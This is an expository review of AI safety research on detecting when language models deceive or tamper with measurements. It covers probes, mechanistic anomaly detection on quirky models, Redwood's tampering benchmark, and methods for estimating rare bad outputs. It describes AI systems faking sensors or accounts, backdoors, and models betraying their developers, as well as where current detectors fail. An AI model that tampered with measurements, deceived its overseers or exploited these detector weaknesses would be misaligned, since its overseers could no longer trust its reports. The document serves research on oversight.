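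They also tried contrast-consistent search, which needs no correct answers for training. It looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. It recovered 54% of the gap when they trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they used all the questions. The second result is disappointing because the point of training without correct answers is to use questions that nobody can check.

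### Fake diamonds in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, uses misleading measurements in the data instead of teaching models false answers. The models learn to predict several measurements that are supposed to show whether some outcome occurred. In some examples every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur, and the task is to distinguish these fake successes from real ones.

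One of the benchmark's four datasets consists of short Python programs based on ARC's vault. The vault is a list that contains a diamond object, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code on it. The measurements are the shine of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest object, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as the diamond and rewrites the functions that report the shine and the description. The robber then removes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive.

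The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. A tenth of the untrusted programs are fake successes, but nothing marks them as such. The other datasets consist of

- stories by GPT-4 about an AI that has to make a profit and sometimes fakes its accounts;
- texts that a model rewrites according to a list of conditional instructions;
- computer programs that may pass all their tests and still be wrong.

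Christiano helped Redwood devise a technique that compares several measurements. If they contradict one another, somebody has probably tampered with at least one. Redwood trains a probe to recognize such cases, in the hope that it will also recognize tampering that falsified every measurement. This worked best on the stories, though far from perfectly, and it beat the simple baselines on the rewritten texts. On the vault programs, four techniques beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues write in their results section that none of the four came close to a probe trained on the true outcomes, but they write in their discussion that some almost matched it.

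No technique beat the simplest baselines on the computer programs. This failure is hard to interpret because the model also predicted the measurements poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.97 for the vault. Neither the rewritten texts nor the computer programs include failed attempts at tampering that leave strong evidence behind, which Christiano's technique looks for. All the examples were also fixed in advance, so no model was trying to avoid detection.

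### What ARC means by an anomaly

Redwood's work drew on mechanistic anomaly detection, which by 2022 was ARC's main approach to latent knowledge. The aim is to find out whether the diamond appears safe for the usual reason, without first defining "safe". An anomaly is a case where the model processes an input abnormally, whether or not the input itself is strange.

ARC proposed roughly the following procedure:

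1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and almost always is.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why it predicts a safe-looking diamond in these situations.
3. Choose a number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the share of these predictions that could be due to tampering.
4. Consider every part of the explanation that still accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the safe-looking predictions.
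5. In a new situation, calculate how much of the prediction each of these parts accounts for. If any of them fails to account for it, treat the situation as suspicious.

In the simplest case, the explanation consists of $N$ separate reasons with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$. Step 4 then keeps every set of reasons $S$ for which

$$\sum_{k\in S}p_k\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k.$$

Suppose the diamond appears safe in 90% of the training cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.9% because a guard stopped a thief, and in 0.1% because somebody tampered with the camera. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5%, a set can leave out the tampering but neither of the other reasons. The procedure will therefore flag a new case of tampering and accept a new case of a guard stopping a thief. But if guards had stopped thieves in only 0.2% of the training cases, a set could leave that reason out too, and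 the procedure would wrongly flag a new case of a guard stopping a thief.

Christiano knew about this problem and proposed adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that one fact explains both the picture and the weight, whereas a thief has to fool the camera and the plate separately. The explanation should therefore also account for why the sensors agree.

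In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi expects the method to raise constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber uses a slightly different drill. He describes a version of the remedy that deletes half of the AI's actions and checks whether the sensors then contradict each other. If the AI had tampered with two cameras, one of them might now show the theft. But the same contradiction would appear if the AI had honestly protected both cameras from a robber who was trying to tamper with them, because deleting half of its actions would leave one camera unprotected. Matolcsi reports that ARC accepts this as a weakness and has no solution yet.

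### What EleutherAI tested instead

ARC has no algorithm for step 2, and EleutherAI's experiments did without it. In the 2023 work on quirky models, Mallen's team recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions and fitted a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to them. For a new question with probe outputs $x$, the anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance,

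$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

which measures how far $x$ is from the mean, given how much the values normally vary and how they vary together. With the best probes, this distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

That score is impressive, but the method only detects unusual values. It does not explain why the model answers as it does or determine whether the usual explanation still applies. A probe alone cannot do this either. *MAD Agenda*, a set of personal research notes, points out that if a bad cause never occurs in a probe's training data, nothing in that training would make the probe respond differently when the cause does occur.

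Detectors could also do well on the quirky models just by noticing that the name "Alice" was missing, because every normal prompt contained it. To prevent this, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained detectors on prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on prompts with other names. With one exception, detection did not improve on any set of questions, and it often got much worse.

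The results also depended heavily on the model and the questions. These are the average AUROCs over all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried, for four of their ten sets:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Tone of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On three sets, Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect, which explains some of the failures on Llama. It did learn to do so for city populations and for reviews, but the detectors still did about as well as guessing. The population questions had very lopsided answers, which may have interfered with the detectors, so the reviews are stronger evidence against them.

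EleutherAI had hoped to do better with attribution patching, which estimates how much replacing a particular component's activations would change the model's output. This is closer to what ARC wants, because it concerns what causes the output. But according to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of these attribution-based methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations. The two types did detect somewhat different things, but simply combining them did not help. Across models and questions, the scores of different activation-based detectors were almost perfectly correlated, while an attribution-based detector had a correlation of only 0.60 with one of them.

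In EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, the team called its Llama results discouraging and said it was giving the work a lower priority. It also found that detection worked when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, and mostly failed when they were close together. This is a problem for the intended use, since nothing guarantees that a deceptive model's activations will be far from their usual values when it matters.

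On Mistral, the standard detector flagged Bob about as well when his rule gave the right answer (0.83) as when it gave the wrong one (0.79). This looks more encouraging, because ARC wants a detector that raises an alarm when a good answer has the wrong cause. But a detector of Bob-like names would produce the same pattern. Adding more names makes this shortcut harder, but the model must still represent which group a name belongs to in order to know how to answer, and a detector may be responding only to that.

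### Planted and unplanted falsehood

The main doubt about all these testbeds is that a falsehood planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that arises in training. A quirky model learned most of what it knows before a small amount of later training taught it to give wrong answers for Bob, and that training may have left the original knowledge almost untouched. The 2023 results offer some evidence for this. The team usually changed the weights only slightly, with a method called LoRA. On the models where the team also tried retraining all the weights, the share of the gap that the best probe recovered was slightly lower, at 69% compared with 76% under LoRA.

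In 2022, before anyone had built a quirky model, Christiano raised a similar concern. He suggested testing detectors on planted backdoors, but called them much more artificial than the distinctions ARC cares about. He also suggested using differences that arise naturally. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the language model does not know the answer, or because the model expects the character not to know it. EleutherAI's quirky models do not test naturally arising differences. Redwood's vault comes closer, because the models had to develop their own way of representing tampering.

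Planted falsehoods still make a useful one-sided test. Christiano wrote that any strategy for detecting mechanistic anomalies should be able to detect backdoors, so failing on a planted anomaly counts against a detector, even if passing proves little. The failure on Llama's answers about reviews is therefore more informative than a near-perfect score on addition. Christiano also proposed a harder version, in which the defender must commit to a detector before an attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. He would have considered reliable wins by the defender meaningful evidence, though ARC's later theorem on backdoors limits how general such wins could be.

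Later testbeds involve models that keep secrets rather than models that give wrong answers. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it both by reading the model's activations and by using only its outputs, so the secret was not hidden well enough to show that reading activations is necessary. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona within the model to reveal what the model knows, instead of training a separate program to read its activations.

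*MechELK* (2026) still includes quirky models in its tests, but its description of 1,200 factual questions does not match the original 12 sets, so its scores may not be comparable with earlier ones. It also uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which models tend to repeat falsehoods from human writing. Researchers did not deliberately train these falsehoods into the models, which is an improvement. But a model that repeats a popular myth may have learned it as true, leaving no hidden knowledge to find.

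Detection works on some planted errors and secrets, but these results offer little evidence that it would work on a model that had learned to deceive by itself. Johnston and colleagues concluded in 2025 that anomaly detectors might be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

### ARC's retreat from the idea

Researchers also dispute whether ARC's version could catch a deceptive model even in principle. Such a model may behave well in training and later betray its developers for the same reason, to gain power, so Matolcsi thinks the betrayal may count as acting for the usual reason. Christiano had argued earlier that the explanation should be about why the model's answers vary. In training, they vary because the model's beliefs vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it betrays people,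 they vary because of its strategy. This seems a fair answer to Matolcsi if an explanation can separate beliefs from strategy, but nobody has shown how to find one that does.

In 2022, about a third of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) research was on applying explanations to anomaly detection. In his 2026 post for ARC, Winer still thinks that a working method would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not want. But he admits that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and writes that ARC has mostly set it aside for now while it first studies why models perform well. This order makes sense, because the procedure cannot start without an explanation.

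Of the six claims, these experiments test only the anomaly claim, and only indirectly, by checking whether unusual activations reveal an unusual cause. Redwood's benchmark is relevant to the safety claim because it involves measurements that differ from the outcome people want, but it determines that outcome with a few lines of Python or a judgment by GPT-4. Neither EleutherAI nor Redwood built an explanation in ARC's sense or used one to estimate a probability, so their results are not evidence for or against the estimation, explanation or finding claims.

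## Estimating the probability of rare outputs in small language models

In ARC's first empirical paper, from October 2024, Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, and Jacob Hilton measured how accurately several methods could estimate the chance that a small trained language model gives a particular rare output. Some of the methods search for inputs that produce this output. These were more accurate than the methods ARC's theory favors, which don't need to find such an input.

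### The task and the budget

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which is higher for tokens that are more likely to come next. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output, a method called sampling at temperature zero. This choice makes the model deterministic, so all the randomness is in the inputs.

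In its general form, the task starts with a model $M$, a distribution $D$ over inputs, and a test $C$ that returns 1 if an output has some property and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))=1]$$

when this probability is too small for naive sampling. Wu and Hilton used the simplest possible test, which checks whether the output is one chosen target token $t$. The quantity to estimate is then $\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)=t]$. The target has no special meaning. In an example from Hilton's talk it is "tree", and the "catastrophe" is that the model ranks "tree" above every other token.

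The models were three transformers (the standard design for language models) with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Each had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and represented its state at each position as 512 numbers. There were eight input distributions. One consists of random hexadecimal characters, and another of Python tokens that always end with a colon. A third starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with random capitals and punctuation, and a fourth is a string of random English words. Each token is drawn independently of the others, so the inputs are mostly nonsense. But the probability of any particular input is easy to calculate, because it is just a product:

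$$p(x)=p_1(x_1)\,p_2(x_2)\cdots p_k(x_k).$$

To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the models on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The hexadecimal inputs had too few such tokens on the larger models, only 159 with two layers and 135 with four, which left 5,926 probabilities to estimate in total. The measured values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency could easily be off by half, while one with a probability of $10^{-5}$ appears about 43,000 times, so its frequency is accurate to within about half a percent.

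Each method had a budget equivalent to about $2^{16}$ runs of the model, or 65,536. Naive sampling is hopeless with so few. For a target with a probability of $10^{-7}$, the expected number of hits is

$$65{,}536\times 10^{-7}\approx 0.0066,$$

so more than 99% of attempts would find nothing and return zero. A lucky attempt with one hit would return 1/65,536, which is about 150 times too high. Even at $10^{-5}$, the top of the range, naive sampling would find nothing about half the time.

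### Searching for the rare output

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from a distribution that makes the event more common, then weighting the results to correct for the change. For example, the chance that ten fair coins all land heads is 1 in 1,024, so tossing the ten coins a hundred times would probably never produce ten heads. If each coin is instead weighted to land heads 90% of the time, ten heads will come up in about 35 of the hundred tosses. Each of these results is $(0.5/0.9)^{10}\approx 0.0028$ times as likely with fair coins as with weighted ones, so it counts as 0.0028 of a hit. The estimate is then $35\times 0.0028/100$, or about 1 in 1,024.

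For a language model, let $p$ be the original input distribution and $q$ the changed one. The same correction gives

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is exact as long as $q$ can produce every input that gives the target. The difficulty is in choosing $q$. The ideal choice would raise the probability of every input that gives the target by the same factor and never produce any other input. Each sample would then be a hit with a weight equal to the right answer, so one sample would be enough. But nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing which inputs give the target. A poor $q$ may concentrate on a small subset of them. The rest then turn up very rarely but with enormous weights, which makes the estimate unreliable.

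The first of the two search methods, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes the probability of each token separately. It sets

$$q_i(x_i)\propto p_i(x_i)\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right),\qquad s_i(x_i)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q}\big[\nabla_{x'}M_t(x')\big]_{i,x_i}.$$

Here $M_t$ is the target's logit, and the gradient $\nabla$ gives a linear approximation to how much that logit would change if token $x_i$ were put in position $i$. The score $s_i(x_i)$ is the average of this estimate over many inputs. If one token's score is higher than another's by $T$, the method multiplies its relative probability by $e$, or about 2.7. A smaller $T$ therefore favors high-scoring tokens more strongly and moves $q$ further from the original distribution. The scores and $q$ depend on each other, so the method has to work them out together.

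ITGIS can fail when the output depends on a relationship between tokens. Suppose the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. No token helps by itself, and ITGIS cannot favor matching pairs because it chooses each token independently.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) deals with this by scoring the whole input at once:

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right).$$

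Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because turning these values into probabilities would require a sum over every possible input. MHIS uses a random walk instead. It starts from some input $x$, picks a position at random, and proposes a new token there, preferring tokens that the gradient suggests will raise the target's logit. It accepts the new input $x'$ with probability

$$\min\!\left\{1,\ \frac{q(x')\,\phi(x\mid x')}{q(x)\,\phi(x'\mid x)}\right\},$$

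where $\phi(x'\mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ from $x$. The unknown sum appears in both $q(x')$ and $q(x)$, so it cancels. After enough steps, the walk visits inputs about as often as $q$ would produce them. The sum still matters for the weights, since

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=Z\exp\!\left(-\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right),\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right)\right],$$

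and so a full estimate also needs a value for $Z$. The rule for proposing tokens comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that people use to find prompts that jailbreak a model. MHIS is therefore quite close to what a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its faults, already does.

### Extrapolating without finding it

ARC prefers, for theoretical reasons, methods that still work when nobody can find an input that produces the bad output. Wu and Hilton call their methods of this kind activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a probability distribution to its internal values, and calculate how often the model would produce the target output if that distribution were right.

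The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), serves as a baseline. For each input it records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit,

$$\Delta_t=M_t(x)-\max_i M_i(x),$$

and treats these differences as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The estimate is roughly the part of this curve above zero. If the target falls short by 10 on average with a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations away and the estimate is about $3\times10^{-7}$. If the standard deviation is 2.2, the estimate is nearly ten times higher. A small error in the fit therefore becomes a very large error in the tail. The curve also cannot be quite right, because the difference is never above zero.

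Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) relies on a weaker assumption. It collects $n$ samples of the model's final activation $v$, the list of 512 numbers from which the model calculates its logits. It first changes coordinates so that the numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which statisticians call whitening. Then it splits each sample into two parts,

$$v^{(i)}=a^{(i)}+b^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the part along one chosen direction $d$ and $b^{(i)}$ is everything else. QLD presumes that the two parts are independent. If they are, the first part of one sample could just as well have occurred with the second part of another. The $n$ real samples therefore yield $n^2$ synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target:

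$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big|\big\{(i,j): a^{(i)}+b^{(j)}\in S\big\}\Big|,$$

where $S$ is the set of activations for which the target has the highest logit.

If the whole budget were used for sampling, $n$ would be $2^{16}$ and there would be $2^{32}$ synthetic samples, as many as the real samples behind the true probabilities. Checking them one at a time would be far too slow, but there is a faster way because all the $a$ parts lie on a single line. For a fixed $b$, the target token has a higher logit than each rival on one side of some point on that line, so it has the highest logit on a single interval. A computer can sort the $a$ parts once and then quickly look up how many fall in the interval for each $b$, so the total time is nearly proportional to $n$.

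For example, suppose the model outputs the target only if both parts take unusual values, each with a probability of 1 in 3,200. In 65,536 samples, each unusual value turns up about 20 times, but probably never both in the same sample. Among its 4.3 billion synthetic samples, QLD finds about $20\times20=400$ that combine them, so it estimates a probability of about $10^{-7}$. Neyman's example of a catastrophe detector similarly multiplies the frequencies of three separate conditions.

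The trick only works if the improbability is split between the two parts. If $a$ had to take a one-in-ten-million value by itself, the samples would probably not contain it and recombining them would not help. Wu and Hilton tried several directions and settled on the shortest vector in the whitened coordinates that makes the model output the target. Hilton said the method looked a little ad hoc. His team had been modeling the logits as Gaussian, but found that this missed the tails and that most of the benefit came from splitting the logits into two pieces.

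### How the scoring works

Squared error is useless for comparing such small numbers. If the truth is $10^{-7}$, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only $10^{-14}$. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability $P$ to the estimate $\hat P$:

$$L(P,\hat P)=\frac{P}{\hat P}-\ln\frac{P}{\hat P}-1.$$

A perfect estimate scores 0. A tenfold overestimate has a ratio of 0.1 and a loss of $0.1+2.30-1=1.40$. A tenfold underestimate has a ratio of 10 and a loss of $10-2.30-1=6.70$. The gap widens quickly for larger errors:

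| Size of the error | Loss if too high | Loss if too low |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Factor of 10 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| Factor of 100 | 3.62 | 94.39 |

The penalty is heavier for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm, which seems right for safety work.

A footnote in the Alignment Research Center's blog post on the paper inverts the ratio, which would swap the last two columns. The paper's order must be the intended one, because both texts describe the loss as a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best by reporting the expected probability. If a forecaster thinks that $P$ is equally likely to be $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-7}$, the best report under the paper's version is the average, about $5\times10^{-6}$. Under the footnote's version, the best report would be about $2\times10^{-7}$, which understates the risk.

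An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and several of the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every estimate $x$ through a correction

$$x\mapsto ax^c+b$$

before scoring it. They fitted the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimize the loss, and scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens. The term $b$ turns a zero into a small positive number.

With this correction, a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would not be penalized, because the fit would divide them by ten. The loss therefore mainly measures how well a method distinguishes more likely targets from less likely ones. Naive sampling returns zero for nearly every target, so after the correction it amounts to guessing the same constant for every token. If the true probabilities were spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, the best constant would score about 2.4, the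 same loss as overestimating every probability by a factor of 28 without the correction.

The fit also requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real catastrophe. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) criticizes the fit for this reason. It reports that without the fit, the search methods often return zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tends to overestimate their probabilities.

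### Search wins on these models

At all three model sizes, both importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, had a lower loss than QLD, and QLD had a lower loss than GLD. GLD was barely better than guessing a constant. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models, and MHIS did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are less like linear functions and depend more on combinations of tokens, which ITGIS ignores.

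The losses varied a lot between input distributions, especially for QLD, as a member of Hilton's audience pointed out. Hilton thought some distributions might just be much harder than others. More samples would probably not have made QLD competitive. When Wu and Hilton increased the number, its performance leveled off below that of the search methods. This suggests that the main problem is QLD's assumption of independence, because more samples reduce random error but cannot make dependent quantities independent.

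The search methods that beat QLD were fairly simple and could probably be improved. Hilton said that his team put a lot of effort into them, but the Alignment Research Center acknowledged in its post that more advanced samplers, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, might have beaten both. The team left such samplers out because it was more excited about activation extrapolation.

This result is disappointing for ARC but not unexpected. A month earlier, in its theoretical post on tail risk, ARC had acknowledged that its approach had not surpassed importance sampling in experiments. QLD did clearly beat naive sampling, so assuming independence can provide information about rare outputs from samples that contain none of them. But QLD analyzes only the model's last layer, and Hilton said that the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the intermediate layers. The comparison also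 did not cleanly separate looking inside a model from treating it as a black box, because both search methods use gradients, which depend on the model's internals.

### The argument from hash functions

ARC's defense is that search must fail on some models for which estimation is still possible. Its example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a widely used function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a given string. Getting close doesn't help either, because changing a single bit of the input scrambles the whole output. An importance sampler would therefore have nothing to guide it. But if the outputs behave like random strings, each has a probability of

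$$2^{-256}\approx 10^{-77},$$

and anyone can work this out without running the model at all.

The example shows that estimating how often something happens can be far easier than making it happen once, but it gives much less support to the methods that Wu and Hilton tested. QLD splits the activation into only two parts, and with the full budget its smallest possible nonzero estimate is $2^{-32}$. On the SHA-256 model, it would almost certainly return zero, as would the search methods.

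The example also does not look much like a trained model. The estimate is easy because the hash function behaves as if it were random, whereas training gives a network a great deal of structure. The Alignment Research Center writes that treating a trained network as a random one would produce a terrible estimate of how often it causes a catastrophe. It illustrates this with logical formulas made up of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_3$ or $x_4$". A random assignment of true and false satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so a natural estimate of the chance of satisfying all $C$ clauses is $(7/8)^C$. This estimate is exactly right on average for formulas chosen at random, but it could be wildly wrong if a training process selected the formula because many assignments satisfy it.

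The simple estimate can be wrong even for models made of hash functions. ARC describes a network whose first layer calculates a random-looking bit $h(x)$ and passes on both $h(x)$ and $x$. The second layer calculates $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two bits agree. They always agree, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 1. But an estimator that models one layer at a time and cannot analyze $h$ will treat the bits as two independent coin flips and return 0.5. If the network compared two 256-bit hashes instead, the same mistake would give an estimate of $2^{-256}$ for something that is certain to happen. To avoid this, the estimator has to account for the fact that the network does the same calculation twice, which is the kind of fact ARC wants an explanation to include.

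A real trigger could still resemble a hash function in that a search would get no signal until an input matched it exactly. Wu and Hilton's targets were easier to search for. Nobody had trained the models to hide the word "tree", and its logit rises and falls with the input, so gradients can guide the search. Search might be much harder if a model behaved badly only under a precise condition, although nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such conditions.

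Researchers could test this on a small scale by building a network that calculates only the first 24 bits of a hash. Each output would have a probability of about $6\times10^{-8}$, within the range that Wu and Hilton studied, and $2^{32}$ runs would produce each one about 256 times. Search should then do no better than naive sampling, and an extrapolation method would have a fair chance to outperform search. Without such a test, the SHA-256 example remains a reason to think better methods are possible in principle, and the measured results still favor search.

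Hilton also argued for estimation on the grounds that an estimator might accept a distribution that nobody can sample from, such as all inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros. If a model would misbehave only on such inputs, developers could then estimate the probability of a catastrophe given one of them. QLD cannot do this because it needs samples to start from.

### Training a model against the estimate

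The last step of ARC's plan is to train a model to lower its estimated probability of a catastrophe. Wu and Hilton argue that this generalizes adversarial training.

With importance sampling, the two are nearly the same. Given samples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from $q$, the estimate is

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x_j)=t].$$

Only inputs that produce the bad output add to this sum. To lower it, developers have to change what the model does on those inputs, which is adversarial training with a weight on each example. A tiny change in the model's parameters usually leaves its top token the same, so in practice they would lower something smoother, such as the target's logit. If the search finds no bad inputs, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to train on.

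Activation extrapolation does not have this limitation. In QLD's estimate, the target can have the highest logit on synthetic activations that no known input produces. Training could therefore make the bad output less likely before anyone had seen it. The Alignment Research Center hopes to apply this to a red team's attempts, much as with the randomized newspaper articles. Even if every attempt so far had failed to fool the model, developers could train against the small probability that one would succeed.

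An estimator that is accurate on ordinary models may become inaccurate once developers train against it, because training would exploit any weakness in the estimator. In the earlier example, the target needs two unusual values, each with a probability of 1 in 3,200. If they are independent, QLD's estimate of $10^{-7}$ is correct. But if training made the two always occur together, the true probability would be 1 in 3,200, and QLD might still return $10^{-7}$ if it used only their separate frequencies. A sample of 65,536 inputs would include about 20 real cases and reveal the error, but sampling would not reveal it if the values were much rarer.

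Wu and Hilton did not train a language model in this way. The nearest evidence comes from Wu's undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), in which he trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to maximize accuracy on a toy task. Accuracy measured on samples doesn't show how to adjust the weights, because a tiny change in them almost never changes an answer. Wu instead trained the networks on an estimate of their accuracy deduced from their weights, and this often worked better than the usual training objective. He calls it the first compelling empirical case of such an estimator beating traditional machine-learning methods. The result shows that training against an estimate can work, though Wu tested it on very small networks and for common events, not rare ones.

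Some existing methods train without finding bad inputs. Latent adversarial training searches for small changes to a model's activations that would cause bad behavior, and trains the model to behave well despite them. The Alignment Research Center compares this to sampling from real activations with random noise added. Such noise may produce activations that no input could cause, and QLD's synthetic samples have the same problem.

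### What the setup leaves out

One of the two main limitations ARC names is that the tokens in each input are independent, which is never true of real text. ITGIS requires this assumption, and MHIS is much easier to run with it. QLD and GLD need only samples, so they could handle realistic text without modification. This is an advantage of extrapolation, but it could not affect the results because the experiments used only inputs with independent tokens.

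The other limitation is that the bad behavior is a single token chosen at temperature zero. Developers worried about one particular token could block it with a filter. The behavior that worries ARC would involve long stretches of text, or a plan that the model carries out over many steps. ARC answers that a formal definition can cover more than it seems to. For instance, "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as GPT-4 ending its answer with "YES" when asked whether the code contains bugs.

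That definition is precise enough for the probability to be estimated, but the methods would not carry over easily. QLD relies on a simple condition on one activation to determine whether the target token has the largest logit. No such condition exists once the model has written many tokens and another model has judged them. MHIS could still search using a suitable score in place of the target's logit, but every step would require generating and judging a whole text. An audience member raised a similar concern with Hilton, who agreed that ARC needs an approach flexible enough for long outputs and outside tools, and that this sounds "scarily ambitious".

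The paper bears on only one of the six claims, the estimation claim, and not very directly. That claim is about mechanistic estimates for random networks, but these networks were trained and QLD is only partly mechanistic. Wu describes activation extrapolation as based on a simplified form of his deductive estimators, which follow a distribution through a network by alternating exact calculations with approximations. QLD skips this for every layer but the last, running the model on samples and using the presumption of independence only at the end.

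The experiments did not test the other five claims. QLD received no explanation of the network, so its weaker performance does not show that a good explanation would not help. The researchers chose the input distributions themselves and defined the bad output as a token, which avoids the problems behind the real-inputs and safety claims.

Wu and Hilton's results came a year before ARC adopted the matching sampling principle, which uses naive sampling as its standard. QLD beat naive sampling with the same amount of compute, at least after the fitted correction. However, Hilton has said that the strongest forms of the conjecture would require beating *any* sampling method, including importance sampling, and that ARC has not shown the principle to hold in realistic transformers. ARC therefore went back to networks with random weights, which have no structure from training.

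## Later estimates of rare behaviour in language models

Other researchers soon began studying rare outputs in language models, mostly because they want to know before release how often a model will fail. They have studied much larger models than Wu and Hilton did, and have looked at events such as a harmful answer rather than the output of a single token. Their results bear on whether anyone can estimate rare behavior in realistic models and, separately, on whether understanding a model's internals helps.

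### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

Parulekar and Liu kept Wu and Hilton's models, input distributions and range of target probabilities, which goes down to $10^{-9}$. Their estimator uses multilevel splitting, a technique from statistical physics. It needs a score $s$ that measures how close a sample is to the rare event, and a series of rising thresholds $L_1<\dots<L_K$, the last of which marks the event itself. With $L_0=-\infty$, the probability of the event is

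$$\Pr(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}).$$

Suppose there are four levels, and one sample in a hundred passes each. The splitting method draws 1,000 samples, of which about 10 pass the first level. It copies those 10 until there are 1,000 again, then changes each copy at random while keeping it above that level. About 10 of the changed copies pass the second level. After four rounds, the estimate is $(10/1000)^4=10^{-8}$, from 4,000 samples. Naive sampling would need 100 million runs on average to produce one case. If the samples at each level were independent, the splitting estimate would typically be off by about 60%, and naive sampling would need about 250 million runs to match that accuracy.

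Changing the copies takes extra computation, and the changed copies may still be too similar to the originals to count as new samples. The score must also rise gradually towards the event. A trigger that worked like a hash function would have no intermediate levels.

Small random changes are easy to make to a list of numbers but awkward to make to text. Parulekar and Liu therefore split on the model's final activation:

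1. Run the model on random inputs, record the final activations, and rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. Fit a Student-t distribution to each coordinate. This looks like a bell curve but gives extreme values more probability.
3. Score an activation by how far the target token's logit exceeds the highest rival logit. The event is a score of zero or more.
4. Draw samples from the fitted distribution and split them, raising the threshold until it reaches zero.

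This method does not search for an input that produces the target, so, like Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method QLD, it may count activations that no text could cause. It also assumes that all 512 coordinates are independent, whereas QLD assumes independence only between two parts. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this assumption, but argue that researchers can at least see it and replace it.

They also replaced the Itakura–Saito loss with one that can stay finite for an estimate of zero, which makes Wu and Hilton's fitted correction unnecessary. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$, the new loss is

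$$q^{\alpha-2}\int_q^p (t-q)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

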